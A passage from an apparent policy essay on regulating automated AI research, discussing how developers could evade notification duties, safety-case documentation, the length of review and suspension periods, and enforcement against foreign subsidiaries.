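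The company can evade the duty to notify by making changes gradually. The model might suggest experiments in January, write the code in March and run the experiments in June, and the company could say that no single step was substantial. Regular reports of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would help, because the regulator could compare the model's work in June with its work in January. The company could also send a notice so vague that it revealed nothing, or send so many that officials missed the important one. The law could address both problems by prescribing what a notice must contain and starting the 30 days only when the notice is complete.

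*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, suggests what such a notice might contain. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. The aim is a "safety case", an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that matching their rigour will be difficult. A regulator could demand the same document before automated research begins. The document would still be the developer's account of its own work, and Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

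Thirty days may also be too short, since METR's staff needed 11 weeks with internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A regulator could work faster if it already had inspectors inside the company. Otherwise it might suspend every important project to gain time, and developers would in effect be working under a permission list.

Another weakness is that the suspension expires. Two six-month orders give the legislature a year to add automated research to the Schedule, and a year would not have been long enough to change the Scottish list for the assisted dying bill. A developer that expected a similar delay could lobby against the amendment until the order expired. Alternatively, the regulator itself could have the power to add the activity to the Schedule, and the legislature could vote to remove it. The restriction would then stay in place if the legislature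 delayed, but the regulator could create prohibitions that no elected body had voted for.

All three clauses would be hard to enforce abroad. Common control would legally cover a foreign subsidiary, but inspectors could not easily enter a data centre in another country or stop work there. The regulator would have to fine the parent company or limit its business at home.
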